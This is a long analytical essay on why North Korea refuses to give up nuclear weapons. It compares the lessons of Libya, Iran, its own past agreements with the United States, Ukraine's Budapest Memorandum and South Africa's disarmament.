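The 2026 war probably did not cause this refusal. Kim had already told his party's congress in February, before the war, that Washington must stop demanding disarmament as a condition for talks. His March speech largely repeated that position, according to Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status*. He accused the United States of "state terrorism and aggression" but did not attack Trump by name, and said that his adversaries could choose confrontation or peaceful coexistence. Han and Bae (2026), in *Assessment of the First Session of the 15th Supreme People’s Assembly*, found his hostility to the United States more explicit than in February. They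 also report that defence's share of the state budget rose only from 15.7 to 15.8 per cent. The war seems to have hardened Kim's language more than his terms, though some experts think it also led him to demand more for returning to talks.

### "Irreversible" status and Trump's offers

On 14 June 2026, two days after the United States, Japan and South Korea restated their goal of complete denuclearization, a North Korean Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the issue "an irreversibly finalised matter". SpaceWar's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026) reports that the spokesperson justified the arsenal partly by citing American arms sales to Seoul and Tokyo. Oh Gyeong-seob of the Korea Institute for National Unification thought the North was preparing for renewed pressure as the Iran war wound down. Park (2026), in *North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify ‘irreversible’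 nuclear status*, quotes him as saying that it was also seeking Chinese support for its build-up.

The Foreign Ministry again called North Korea's nuclear status irreversible in September, after the IAEA adopted a resolution criticising the programme. Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, accused the agency of "double standards" for ignoring what she called American proliferation and South Korea's plans for nuclear submarines, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible' after UN atomic agency rebuke* (2026).

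The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump tried to reach Kim in 2025 through existing telephone lines and other channels but heard nothing back, according to NV's *Trump’s efforts to contact Kim Jong Un are met with silence* (2026). American officials then waited outside North Korea's UN mission in Manhattan and handed a letter to a passing diplomat, who later returned it unopened to an American representative. Press TV's *Kim Jong Un ignores Trump's ‘outreach’ amid Washington’s refusal* (2026), an Iranian state outlet's summary of the same report, adds that the two sides explored a meeting during Trump's Asian trip in the autumn of 2026, but Kim set conditions that Washington would not accept.

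The administration had reportedly considered formally ending the Korean War and opening talks without an explicit demand for dismantlement, perhaps in return for limits on nuclear and missile tests. Such a deal would require Kim to rely much less on an American promise, because he would keep all his warheads and could resume testing if Washington broke its word.

On 24 November 2026 Trump said that he and Kim were not currently exchanging letters but could resume at once. He said the letters would be about "nuclearization", and the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh could not tell whether he had misspoken (Hankyoreh's *Trump: Letters With Kim Jong Un Could Resume at Once* (2026)).

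### Why Israel and the United States attacked Iran

North Korea holds that Iran was attacked because it had no bomb. Kelly (2025), in *My latest for Foreign Policy*, lists three events that show the value of nuclear weapons: the Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, Trump's failure to carry out his 2017 threats against North Korea, and Russia's success in limiting Western help to Ukraine. The MIT Security Studies Program's *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* argues that Iran's failure vindicates North Korea, which moved steadily towards a weapon while Iran stopped just short of building one.

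Iran's lack of a bomb does not fully explain why the United States and Israel attacked it, because most countries without one are not attacked. They also needed a reason to attack. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack either. In October 2024, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel, which is widely believed to have them. The more defensible claim is that a bomb deters a war to overthrow the government, such as the one the United States and Israel began in February 2026.

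Brewer argues that Iran's nuclear programme helped cause the 2025 attack. Iran was relying on the threat that it would build a bomb if Israel struck. In April 2024 a senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards warned that even Israeli threats against nuclear sites might change Iran's nuclear policy. For such a threat to work, Israel had to believe that Iran would build a bomb if attacked, could finish before Israel stopped it, and would hold back if left alone.

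Israel had reason to doubt all three. It had attacked targets inside Iran twice in 2024 without provoking a rush for a bomb. Its intelligence was good enough that it was confident of detecting such a rush in time. And Iran's secret weapons research made any promise of restraint less believable. The political scientist Tristan Volpe, on whose work Brewer draws, argues that a state has the most bargaining power when it can make fissile material but has not gone much further, because beyond that point its assurances are hard to believe even though its threats are credible.

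Iranian officials seem to have noticed the danger. They made fewer public threats to build a bomb in October 2024, when an Israeli attack on the nuclear sites was more likely than in April.

Israel avoided the main enrichment plants that October, possibly because Iran's threat had worked. Brewer gives more weight to pressure from Biden, who wanted to contain the war. Israel struck the plants eight months later, once Trump was willing to allow it.

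Iran's closeness to a bomb explains the 2025 attack better than the 2026 one. The 2025 bombing had removed Iran's quickest route to a weapon, yet Iran suffered a larger attack in 2026. Disarming by agreement might still have protected Iran better than losing its plants to bombs did. Iran still had uranium enriched to 60 per cent and kept inspectors away from it, so its enemies could not confirm that the danger had passed.

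Other explanations centre on Israel and American politics rather than the nuclear deal. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that the decisive factor was Israel's willingness to accept the losses of war. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the Hamas attack of 2023 made it more willing to accept casualties. The government went ahead with the June 2025 campaign even though Israeli planners expected much heavier civilian losses than the country suffered. North Korea was luckier, because South Korea's leaders refused to risk a war.

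RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, attributes the American decision in 2026 partly to pressure from Netanyahu and pro-Israel lobbyists. Toda Peace Institute's *Tehran, Caracas, why not Pyongyang* points to a change in Trump, who used force much less freely in his first term. These accounts don't explain the timing. Israel had wanted to stop Iran's programme for two decades, but it struck the enrichment plants from the air only after Iran's allies and air defences had collapsed and an American president had stopped objecting.

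Each explanation gives different advice to a state that is deciding what to do with its programme.

| Why the attacks happened | If the state disarms | If it stops just short of a bomb | If it builds a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran had no bomb | It is exposed | It is exposed | It is safer once it can retaliate |
| Iran was too close to a bomb | It removes a motive for attack, if others can verify this | It is in the most dangerous position | It must first pass through that position |
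| Israel was willing to fight and Trump agreed | Its safety depends on its enemies' other aims | It may be safe if no enemy will risk a war | It may succeed if no enemy will risk a war |

The first two explanations both count against Iran's strategy of waiting at the nuclear threshold, but they lead to opposite conclusions about what a state should do instead. A state that decides to build a weapon has to hide its work or be well defended during the dangerous period before the weapon is ready. CFR's *Better Than Nothing Deals* warns that Iran could now copy North Korea by hiding its work until it is ready to test. Other governments would find this work much harder to detect without inspectors in the country.

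North Korea already has nuclear weapons, so the danger would come from giving them up. If Kim dismantled his warheads, he would still have the engineers who built them and perhaps some hidden uranium. North Korea would then be much like Iran in 2025, with no nuclear weapon but enough latent capability to worry its enemies. It would still have its artillery, but Kim would need to trust Washington more at that stage than at any other.

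### What the Iranian government's survival means for North Korea

The Iranian government survived the 2026 war without nuclear weapons. In *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, an article for the website 19FortyFive, the defence analyst Bruce Bennett (2026) argues that its survival weakens one of Washington's main threats against North Korea. The United States and South Korea have declared that any North Korean nuclear attack on the South "will result in the end of that regime". Such a threat requires both the will and the ability to carry it out, and Bennett doubts that the allies have the ability.

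On the first day of the attack on Iran, American forces hit about 1,000 targets and Israeli fighters flew 700 sorties. They had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were and killed many of them, yet Iran's government structure survived. Bennett expects that the United States will almost certainly never know as much about where North Korea's leaders are. A 2022 North Korean law also provides for an automatic nuclear launch if an attack endangers the country's command system, so an attempt to prevent nuclear war by killing Kim could instead start one.

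Iran is an imperfect test of this threat. The United States fought there with conventional weapons, for aims that much of the world disputed. After a nuclear attack on Seoul, it would have far more reason to keep fighting and could use nuclear weapons itself. The threat is also aimed at Kim personally, and Khamenei's death gives him little reassurance about his own safety.

Still, the war complicates Kim's claim that nuclear weapons are the true guarantee of a state's existence. Iran's government survived without them, using missiles, drones and control of a shipping lane. According to Defense Priorities, Washington had apparently expected a quick surrender or a popular uprising. But Iran lost its supreme leader and suffered heavy damage, so Kim has little reason to prefer Iran's defences to his own, though he may add some of them. KEI's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning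 From the Iran War* predicts that the war will encourage North Korea to bury more facilities, disperse its missiles and build its own drones. It also warns that Kim may become willing to use nuclear weapons earlier in a crisis.

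## North Korea's own agreements with the United States

North Korea has dealt with American promises for longer than Libya or Iran did. It made nuclear agreements with the United States in 1994, 2005 and 2012, and Kim and Trump tried to reach another in Hanoi in 2019. If Qaddafi's overthrow in 2011 or the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 changed North Korea's conduct, the way its diplomats bargained should have changed afterward.

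### The 1994 Agreed Framework

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had secretly made plutonium, possibly enough for one or two bombs, according to Wertz's *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy* (2018). North Korea refused to let them investigate further, and in 1994 it unloaded spent fuel from its Yongbyon reactor that could have yielded more plutonium. The Clinton administration considered sanctions and a military strike. In June former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and agreed on the outline of a deal with Kim Il Sung, Kim Jong Un's grandfather. Kim Il Sung died in July, but the two governments still signed the Agreed Framework in October.

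Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant and to stop building two larger reactors. The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, which are less useful for making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. It would also supply heavy oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, until the first of these was ready. Washington also promised "formal assurances" against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons, and both governments promised to move towards normal relations (*Agreed Framework*, "The World and Japan" Database).

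The order of steps gave each side some protection. North Korea had to freeze its plants within a month but did not have to finish dismantling them until the new reactors were complete. It also had to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear work before receiving the key nuclear components.

In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to get the reactors financed and built. The deal was an executive agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, he depended heavily on Congress to carry it out. Congress controlled the budget and was reluctant to pay for the oil, so shipments came late. Work on the reactors also went slowly, and the two countries never opened the liaison offices they had promised.

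North Korea kept its plutonium plants frozen for eight years, including two unfinished reactors that the CIA estimated could have made enough plutonium for dozens of weapons a year. But by 1998 American intelligence agencies saw signs that North Korea was trying to acquire enrichment technology. The freeze did not mention enrichment by name, but seeking the technology was still a breach, because North Korea had promised in the Agreed Framework to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea in which both renounced enrichment plants.

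In January 2002 President George W. Bush put North Korea in an "axis of evil" with Iraq and Iran. A leaked Pentagon review then listed it as a possible nuclear target, which Pyongyang called a violation of earlier American assurances. In October American diplomats confronted the North Koreans about uranium enrichment and reported that they had admitted it, though Pyongyang later denied this. Washington stopped the fuel oil shipments promised under the 1994 Agreed Framework, and North Korea declared the agreement void, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and began extracting plutonium from its stored reactor fuel.

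John Bolton later wrote that the intelligence on enrichment was "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter the agreement. The American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, who first visited Yongbyon in 2004, thinks ending the agreement was a disastrous choice. In *Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin argue that Washington responded to a suspected uranium programme by freeing North Korea to restart its plutonium programme, which was much closer to producing a bomb. In October 2002 the country had no nuclear weapons and less than a few kilograms of plutonium, according to the Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point*. Within three years it had separated enough plutonium for at least half a dozen weapons.

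### The 2005 joint statement

China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States began the Six-Party Talks with North Korea in 2003. In the *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2005), North Korea committed itself to "abandoning all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs". The other parties offered energy aid and steps towards normal relations. The United States also affirmed that it had "no intention to attack or invade" North Korea with nuclear or conventional weapons. This was only a political security assurance, but Libya never got one from Washington in writing, and the Iran nuclear deal did not contain one.

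The six governments agreed to proceed by "action for action" but did not specify the first actions. They also avoided their main dispute, over a light-water reactor. Kim Kye Gwan, the diplomat who would denounce Bolton in 2018, had told Hecker that August that there would be no deal without one. In the statement, the parties agreed only to discuss a reactor "at an appropriate time". Washington then issued its own statement, in which, according to Hecker and Serbin, it retreated from key provisions.

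Just before the talks ended, the US Treasury had also accused a bank in Macau, Banco Delta Asia, of laundering money for North Korea. The Macau authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean funds. Washington had a legitimate complaint about smuggling and counterfeiting, but the timing made its promise of better relations hard to believe. North Korea stopped negotiating, and in October 2006 it carried out its first nuclear test.

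The test made Bush more willing to bargain. In 2007 North Korea shut down Yongbyon, let inspectors back in and began disabling the plants there, in return for oil and the release of its frozen money. It was also caught helping Syria build a reactor suited to making plutonium. Israel bombed the reactor that September. In June 2008 North Korea handed over a declaration of its nuclear work that left out uranium enrichment, its nuclear dealings abroad and its work on weapons. The documents it supplied carried traces of highly enriched uranium.

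The talks broke down over inspections. North Korean negotiators agreed orally to some checks in October 2008, and Bush took the country off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The negotiators then refused to put acceptable terms in writing. North Korea protested, with some justification, that promised oil had arrived late. After the Security Council condemned its rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a second nuclear bomb.

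Both sides could reverse most of their concessions. Hecker judged that North Korea could undo its work at Yongbyon in less than a year. Bush lifted sanctions under one law and reimposed many of them under another.

### The Leap Day agreement of 2012

The agreement announced on 29 February 2012 was much smaller. The United States would provide 240,000 tonnes of food aid. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and let IAEA inspectors return, according to *U.S.-DPRK Food/Nuclear Announcement* from CSIS, an American think tank.

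The two governments issued separate statements instead of signing one text. North Korea promised to hold back only "while productive dialogues continue", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Agrees to Nuclear Halt*. Within weeks it announced that it would launch a satellite for the centenary of Kim Il Sung's birth, arguing that this was not a missile launch. The United States and the Security Council disagreed, since the rocket technology is largely the same. The launch went ahead in April and failed, and Washington cancelled the food aid.

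Obama took the launch as proof that North Korea could not be trusted. Hecker and Serbin think he should have kept the deal anyway, because the United States would have learned a lot from inspectors at Yongbyon and North Korea learned little from a satellite launch that failed. Over the next couple of years, North Korea doubled the size of its centrifuge plant at Yongbyon.

### Hanoi, February 2019

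The Hanoi summit ended without an agreement. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said at a press conference that his country had offered to permanently dismantle its plutonium and uranium production plants at Yongbyon, with American experts watching, and to permanently halt nuclear and long-range missile tests. In return, it wanted the UN to lift five of its 11 sets of sanctions, those that hurt the civilian economy, according to CNN's *North Korea asked for only a partial lifting of sanctions at summit* (2019).

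Trump had already told reporters that the North Koreans "wanted the sanctions lifted in their entirety" (The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference in Hanoi, Vietnam*, 2019). Ri was right about the number, but Trump was closer on the effect. The sanctions, imposed in 2016 and 2017, restricted North Korea's oil imports and its exports of coal, iron and other minerals. Lifting them would have left only the limits on arms, luxury goods and items with military uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The February 2019 Trump-Kim Hanoi Summit*. An official quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Special Briefing Peninsula Hotel* put the value at "many, many billions of dollars". The official said that because North Korea would not freeze the rest of its weapons work, the money would in effect subsidise that work (The Jerusalem Post's *NKorea wanted most sanctions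 lifted*).

The offer also left out a second enrichment plant, which Trump wanted included, and Pompeo pointed out that Kim would still have his warheads and missiles and would not have declared what he owned. Haggard (2020), in *John Bolton on the Summits 2*, thinks that even the Yongbyon part was vague. It seems to have meant a freeze and a drawn-out closure of certain plants, with no detailed plan for monitoring them. Ri called it the biggest step his country could take "at the present stage" of trust.

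The former State Department official Joel Wit published *Fallout*, a history of these negotiations, in 2025. A review of it in 38 North, *The Incoherence of the Policymakers* (2025), suggests that Kim would not add the second plant, at Kangson, because North Korea wants enrichment for power reactors and fears inspectors roaming outside Yongbyon. An American team mapped North Korea's heavy industry after the Second World War, and the maps later helped American bombers in the Korean War. A simpler explanation is that Kangson would have let Kim keep making bomb material after he was compensated for closing Yongbyon.

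Accounts of the final hours differ. Another review, Sino-NK's *North Korea's Place on the Chessboard* (2026), says Kim repeatedly declined to trade Yongbyon for sanctions relief because "his people" would not allow it. But Trump, Ri and Bolton all said Kim offered Yongbyon, so he more likely refused to give up anything beyond it.

After the Hanoi summit, Bolton said Trump would not accept an "action for action kind of arrangement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Hanoi Summit Ends Abruptly* (2019). The United States had endorsed that principle in 2005. The Nation's *The Trump-Kim Talks Ended Abruptly* reports that Choe Son Hui, North Korea's vice foreign minister, warned that she could not guarantee the offer would come again. Hecker and Serbin blame Bolton for persuading Trump to walk away. Haggard thinks both leaders overreached, as does Sigal (2020) in *Paved with Good Intentions*.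 Kim had arrived with no fallback and would not change his proposal even slightly. The last serious talks between the two governments took place in Stockholm that October and achieved little.

### Did North Korea change course after Libya and Iran?

| Event abroad | North Korea's position before it | What North Korea did next |
|---|---|---|
| Washington rewards Libya, 2004–2006 | It was separating plutonium | Promised in 2005 to abandon its weapons, then tested one in October 2006 |
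| Qaddafi falls, August–October 2011 | It had tested two bombs and was in talks with Washington | Agreed to suspend tests and enrichment at Yongbyon in February 2012 |
| The United States leaves the Iran nuclear deal, May 2018 | It had declared its nuclear force complete and agreed to a summit | Offered to close plants at Yongbyon in February 2019 |
| Israel and the United States attack Iran, June 2025 | It had passed a 2022 law calling its nuclear status irreversible | Repeated its refusal to disarm |

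Libya's example cannot explain North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. Libya was then a success story for disarmament, and Washington had removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism only four months earlier.

The 2012 agreement is the most telling case because North Korea kept negotiating limits on its nuclear program after its Foreign Ministry said in March 2011 that Libya proved the folly of disarming. American and North Korean officials held three rounds of talks between July and December 2011, while NATO was helping to overthrow Qaddafi and in the weeks after his death. John Park, in *U.S.-North Korea Agreement*, says the two sides had essentially settled the deal and were due to announce it in mid-December, when Kim Jong Il died.

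North Korea and the United States negotiated narrower limits over time. In 2005 North Korea promised in writing to give up every nuclear weapon. In 2012 it offered only a pause, and in 2019 only some of the plants that make bomb material. Muammar Gaddafi's overthrow in Libya in 2011 may have contributed, but the change began earlier. Hecker and Serbin date North Korea's decision to put weapons ahead of diplomacy to the autumn of 2008, and in 2009 it announced that its earlier agreements no longer bound it. As its arsenal grew, North Korea also had more to lose by disarming.

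The fall of Qaddafi and the American exit from the Iran deal did not stop North Korea from bargaining. At most, they reduced what it was willing to offer.

### Four explanations for keeping the bomb

North Korea may have started learning from the fate of others long before 2011. The analyst who wrote about Libya for 38 North that year thought Pyongyang had already drawn the same conclusion twice, after Mikhail Gorbachev made arms concessions to the West and lost the Soviet Union, and after Saddam accepted inspections and was invaded. Iraq fits the dates better than Libya does, because North Korean state media were openly discussing a "nuclear deterrent force" by June 2003, less than three months after the invasion. But the Agreed Framework had collapsed only months before, so it is hard to say which event mattered more. And if North Korea had concluded from the Soviet collapse that it should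 never disarm, the freeze it accepted in 1994 is difficult to explain.

Hecker and Wit put more weight on North Korea's own broken deals. Hecker thinks Pyongyang pursued weapons and diplomacy together and favoured whichever was working. In slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022), he rejects the charge that North Korea cheated on every agreement, which he thinks lets the United States "off the hook too easily". Events partly support him, since North Korea separated plutonium after the 1994 deal failed, tested a bomb after the 2005 deal stalled and expanded enrichment after the 2012 deal collapsed.

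North Korea was already seeking enrichment technology by 1998 and may have been helping Syria since 1997, while the Agreed Framework was still in force. It may have been hedging in case the United States did not keep its commitments, or it may never have meant to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's review of Hecker's *Hinge Points* notes that his argument assumes cooperation was possible with the right incentives. Sino-NK's reviewer thinks Wit makes North Korea look more reliable than it was, though Wit acknowledges that its behaviour convinced many Americans it could not be trusted.

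Domestic politics explains some of the timing. Kim Jong Il had a stroke in August 2008, as the inspection talks were failing, and the leadership turned to arranging the succession. In 2012 the new leader, Kim Jong Un, chose to launch a rocket for his grandfather's centenary even though it meant giving up 240,000 tonnes of food aid. Sigal reports that opponents of engagement in Pyongyang pushed back after the Hanoi summit. Wertz describes a broader argument that the Kim family needs the weapons and a foreign enemy to justify its rule. But the deaths of leaders did not end diplomacy by themselves. Talks continued after Kim Il Sung's death and produced the 1994 agreement three months later, and Kim Jong Il's death delayed the 2012 agreement by about ten weeks.

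The most pessimistic view is that North Korea always intended to have the bomb. Robert Gallucci, who led the American team in 1994 and so has no obvious reason to belittle negotiation, writes in *The U.S. Failure to Disarm North Korea* (2025) that Kim Il Sung saw nuclear weapons as essential to his country's survival as early as the 1980s. Victor Cha of CSIS says in *North Korea As It Is*, published in Foreign Affairs, that officials could see in the early 1990s that the North was intent on getting them. In CSIS's *The Case for a Cold Peace with North Korea* (2026), he argues that Washington should stop putting denuclearization first and seek a "cold peace" that manages the threat. Thae Yong-ho, a North Korean diplomat who defected from the London embassy in 2016, said Kim Jong Un would not give up the weapons for any amount of money. Thae knew how the elite talked, but he was posted abroad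 and had not sat in on Kim's decisions.

This explanation accounts well for the secret enrichment and the incomplete declaration of 2008. It accounts less well for North Korea's decision to abandon its two large, unfinished reactors after 1994. A government set on building the largest arsenal it could would be reluctant to give up the capacity to make dozens of bombs a year, though North Korea was then facing famine and a possible American attack. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can count any refusal as evidence for it and dismiss any concession as a trick.

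North Korea's leaders probably wanted at least the option of a bomb from the start and were willing to trade away parts of the programme. Failed deals made them less willing to trade and gave them time to build more. They could later cite Libya and Iran as a persuasive public argument for a position they had largely reached by 2009.

### What Kim's public statements can prove

None of this shows that the Libya argument is insincere, since Kim may both believe it and use it because it is convenient. His public statements show what he wants others to think and make some later choices more embarrassing for him, but they cannot show which belief motivated him, especially as he has said opposite things. When a reporter in Hanoi asked whether he was ready to give up his nuclear weapons, he replied, "If I'm not willing to do that, I won't be here right now" (The American Presidency Project's *Remarks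 Prior to an Expanded Bilateral Meeting* (2019)). Davenport reports that in September 2025 he said he would "never ever" give them up.

Kim may have changed his mind between the two, lied in one of them, or understood the question differently. In 2013 a North Korean official defined the denuclearization of the peninsula as the total removal of the American nuclear threat, with the North disarming as part of a worldwide process. Kim could truthfully have said in Hanoi that he was willing to do that without intending to hand over any warheads soon.

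North Korean leaders have also been more flexible in private than in public. In their propaganda they demand that American troops leave South Korea, but according to Wertz they privately indicated in 1992, 2000 and 2018 that the troops could stay. A public refusal to bargain is therefore weaker evidence of their position than a refusal of a specific private offer. We can learn more about Kim's present attitude from the American letter that a North Korean diplomat returned unopened than from another speech about Libya.

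### South Korea's refusal to risk war

North Korea's desire for a bomb does not explain how such a poor country built one while the United States was trying to stop it. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, conclude that academic theories of proliferation underestimated North Korea and need adjusting. Pyung Hwa Park and Uri Kidron, writing for 38 North in June 2026, disagree with them and with Cha and Wit, who stress the failures of American policy. Park and Kidron think the most important factor was that South Korea, unlike Israel, refused to risk a war.

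Park and Kidron's main example is June 1994, when South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, learned that the United States was planning to strike Yongbyon. By his own account, he summoned the American ambassador, James Laney, and then told Clinton that a war would kill countless people and that he would be "committing a sin before history". Fourteen years later, according to a leaked American cable, Kim privately told a US diplomat that he regretted stopping the attack. Park and Kidron add that his two successors, Kim Dae-jung and Roh Moo-hyun, never treated force as an option either.

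The memoir gives Kim Young-sam a flattering role, but Clinton's officials already knew that a strike could start a devastating war, and Carter's visit the same month offered them an alternative. It is also misleading to treat restraint and diplomacy as alternatives here, because the attack that Seoul opposed would have ruled out the agreement that froze the plutonium plants for eight years. But Park and Kidron explain, as the other accounts do not, that each time an agreement failed, North Korea could go back to building weapons without being bombed.

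The 1994 nuclear crisis weakens Kim Jong Un's claim that only nuclear weapons keep his country safe. North Korea then had at most enough plutonium for one or two bombs and had never tested one, yet the fear of a war that would devastate Seoul helped prevent an American attack. Kim might reply that this protection depended on who was president in South Korea, and that he would rather not rely on it.

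## Ukraine, South Africa and other states that gave up nuclear weapons

If Kim is right about what happens to states that disarm, the same should be true of countries North Korea seldom or never mentions. Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus and South Africa all gave up nuclear weapons, which Libya, Iran and Iraq never had. Russia later invaded Ukraine, but nobody has attacked the other three.

### What Ukraine held in 1991

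When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left more than 4,500 nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. More than half were tactical weapons, meant for the battlefield, and these had all gone to Russia by May 1992. That left about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 long-range bombers. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the disarmament talks, gives these figures in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a debate about a book by the nuclear scholar Mariana Budjeryn.

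Only Russia's president had the briefcase and code needed to authorise a launch. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked his specialists for a button that would block one, but they couldn't make it work. Instead, he shared a spoken code with the general who commanded the missiles in Ukraine, and the general was not supposed to obey Moscow without it. Kravchuk could therefore probably stop a launch if the general stayed loyal.

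Ukrainian troops had physical custody of the warheads. Budjeryn originally wrote that Moscow ran the central storage sites, but she now accepts Pifer's correction that Ukraine's armed forces took them over in 1992.

### The Budapest Memorandum

In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the strategic warheads to Russia. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in them with reactor fuel, and the United States would fund the destruction of the missiles, silos and bombers. Ukraine also got relief from its oil and gas debts, according to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024).

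Ukraine had wanted security guarantees as well. What it got was a six-paragraph memorandum, which it signed with Russia, Britain and the United States in Budapest on 5 December 1994. In the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), the three powers reaffirm that they will:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
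- not threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
- not use economic coercion to gain advantages over it;
- seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state.

In the last paragraph, all four governments agree to consult if a question arises about these commitments.

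No version of the Budapest Memorandum obliges any signatory to defend Ukraine or sets a penalty for breaking it. The pledge to go to the Security Council did not cover an invasion with conventional weapons, and Russia could veto any action there anyway. The English title uses the word "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use a word that normally means "guarantees". All three texts are equally valid, so Ukrainians could reasonably have expected more than the Americans meant to give.

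The weak wording was deliberate. American officials blocked Kyiv's attempts to trade its arsenal for real guarantees, according to research by Bogden described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023).

The last strategic warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996. In early 2014 Russia seized Crimea and instigated fighting in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine called for the consultations provided for in the Budapest Memorandum, but Russia refused to attend (Cruise, *The Budapest Memorandum*, 2026). In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion, and the war was still going on in December 2026. That month Bill Clinton, who had signed the memorandum for the United States, wrote that Ukraine had met its obligations and had every right to expect the other signatories to honour theirs (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine kept its word*, 2026).

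Russia broke the Budapest Memorandum by attacking Ukraine, but the United States and Britain had never promised to fight for Ukraine. The attack is therefore good evidence that a written security assurance may offer very little protection against a powerful neighbour, though it does little to show that the United States breaks its promises.

The war also supports the North Korean view that nuclear weapons are worth having. Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian nuclear scholar, argues that fear of nuclear escalation led President Biden to say at the outset that he would not send American troops. A strategist in Pyongyang could conclude that Russia benefited from its nuclear weapons and that Ukraine suffered because it had none.

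### Could Ukraine have kept the weapons?

Pifer calls the idea of Ukraine keeping its nuclear weapons a nonstarter. He told Averre (2026), in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin*, that most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia and would have been hugely expensive to replace. Budjeryn also says Ukraine lacked the money, though it had the know-how. It had no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, so it could not have replaced the warheads as they aged. Its economy was shrinking, and Pifer thinks it would have lost Western aid, loans and its partnership with NATO if it had kept the weapons.

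By contrast, The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* argues that documents from American, British, German and UN archives contradict the claims that Ukraine could not have operated the weapons and that they would have done little for its security. Ukraine's factories had produced 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles, according to Sinovets, and its soldiers were already guarding the warheads. Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in parliament, believed that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made the country safer.

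Ukraine might well have got some of the warheads working within a few years. Keeping them usable until 2014 would have been much harder, and Ukraine would have had to survive the early years while both Moscow and Washington opposed it. When Kravchuk paused the transfer of tactical weapons in 1992, Russian officials warned that those left in Ukraine "may be destroyed at their current locations". Ukraine, like Iran later, would have been in most danger before it had a usable deterrent.

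The choice to give up nuclear weapons looked different to Ukraine's leaders in the early 1990s than it does today. Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv at the time that Russia would start a major war. Pifer accepts that Ukraine might have decided differently if its leaders had seriously expected one.

### Kazakhstan and Belarus

Kazakhstan and Belarus also inherited Soviet warheads, sent them to Russia and received matching assurances in Budapest on the same day as Ukraine. The historian Robin Möser notes in his comments on Budjeryn's book that each government's willingness to disarm depended heavily on its relations with Russia. Ukraine had the worst relations with Moscow and bargained the hardest.

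Relations with Moscow also help to explain why Russia later invaded Ukraine, which was moving towards the West, but not Belarus or Kazakhstan. The wording of the assurances cannot explain the difference, because Russia gave all three countries the same written promises.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It planned seven bombs and completed six, for about $200 million, according to Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw their dismantling. The government meant the bombs to frighten the West into stepping in if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, and did not plan to use them in battle. It would first secretly tell the United States or another power about them. If that brought no help, it would consider announcing them publicly or testing one underground.

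F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. The country closed its enrichment plant in February 1990, began dismantling its bombs that July and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It kept the programme secret until March 1993, when De Klerk disclosed it to parliament (De Klerk 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). South Africa did not disarm in exchange for a promise from a foreign government, although De Klerk expected disarmament to bring better relations and trade in nuclear technology. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined the treaty.

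De Klerk said the bombs had become "superfluous". The Cold War was ending, and 50,000 Cuban troops were to leave nearby Angola under an agreement of December 1988. Steward (2009), who was De Klerk's chief of staff, writes in *Hiroshima and the World* that the government also gave up the bombs because it had decided to negotiate with the black majority and thought a settlement would protect the country better than nuclear weapons could.

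All three men had served the old government and had reason to describe its motives generously. Babbage, in *White Elephants*, argues that the government disarmed to keep nuclear weapons from the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to govern next. Möser's book *Disarming Apartheid* (2024) also describes the pressure from sanctions and embargoes. The government could have had all these motives, but it would probably not have destroyed its bombs just to keep them from the ANC if it had still expected a Soviet-backed invasion.

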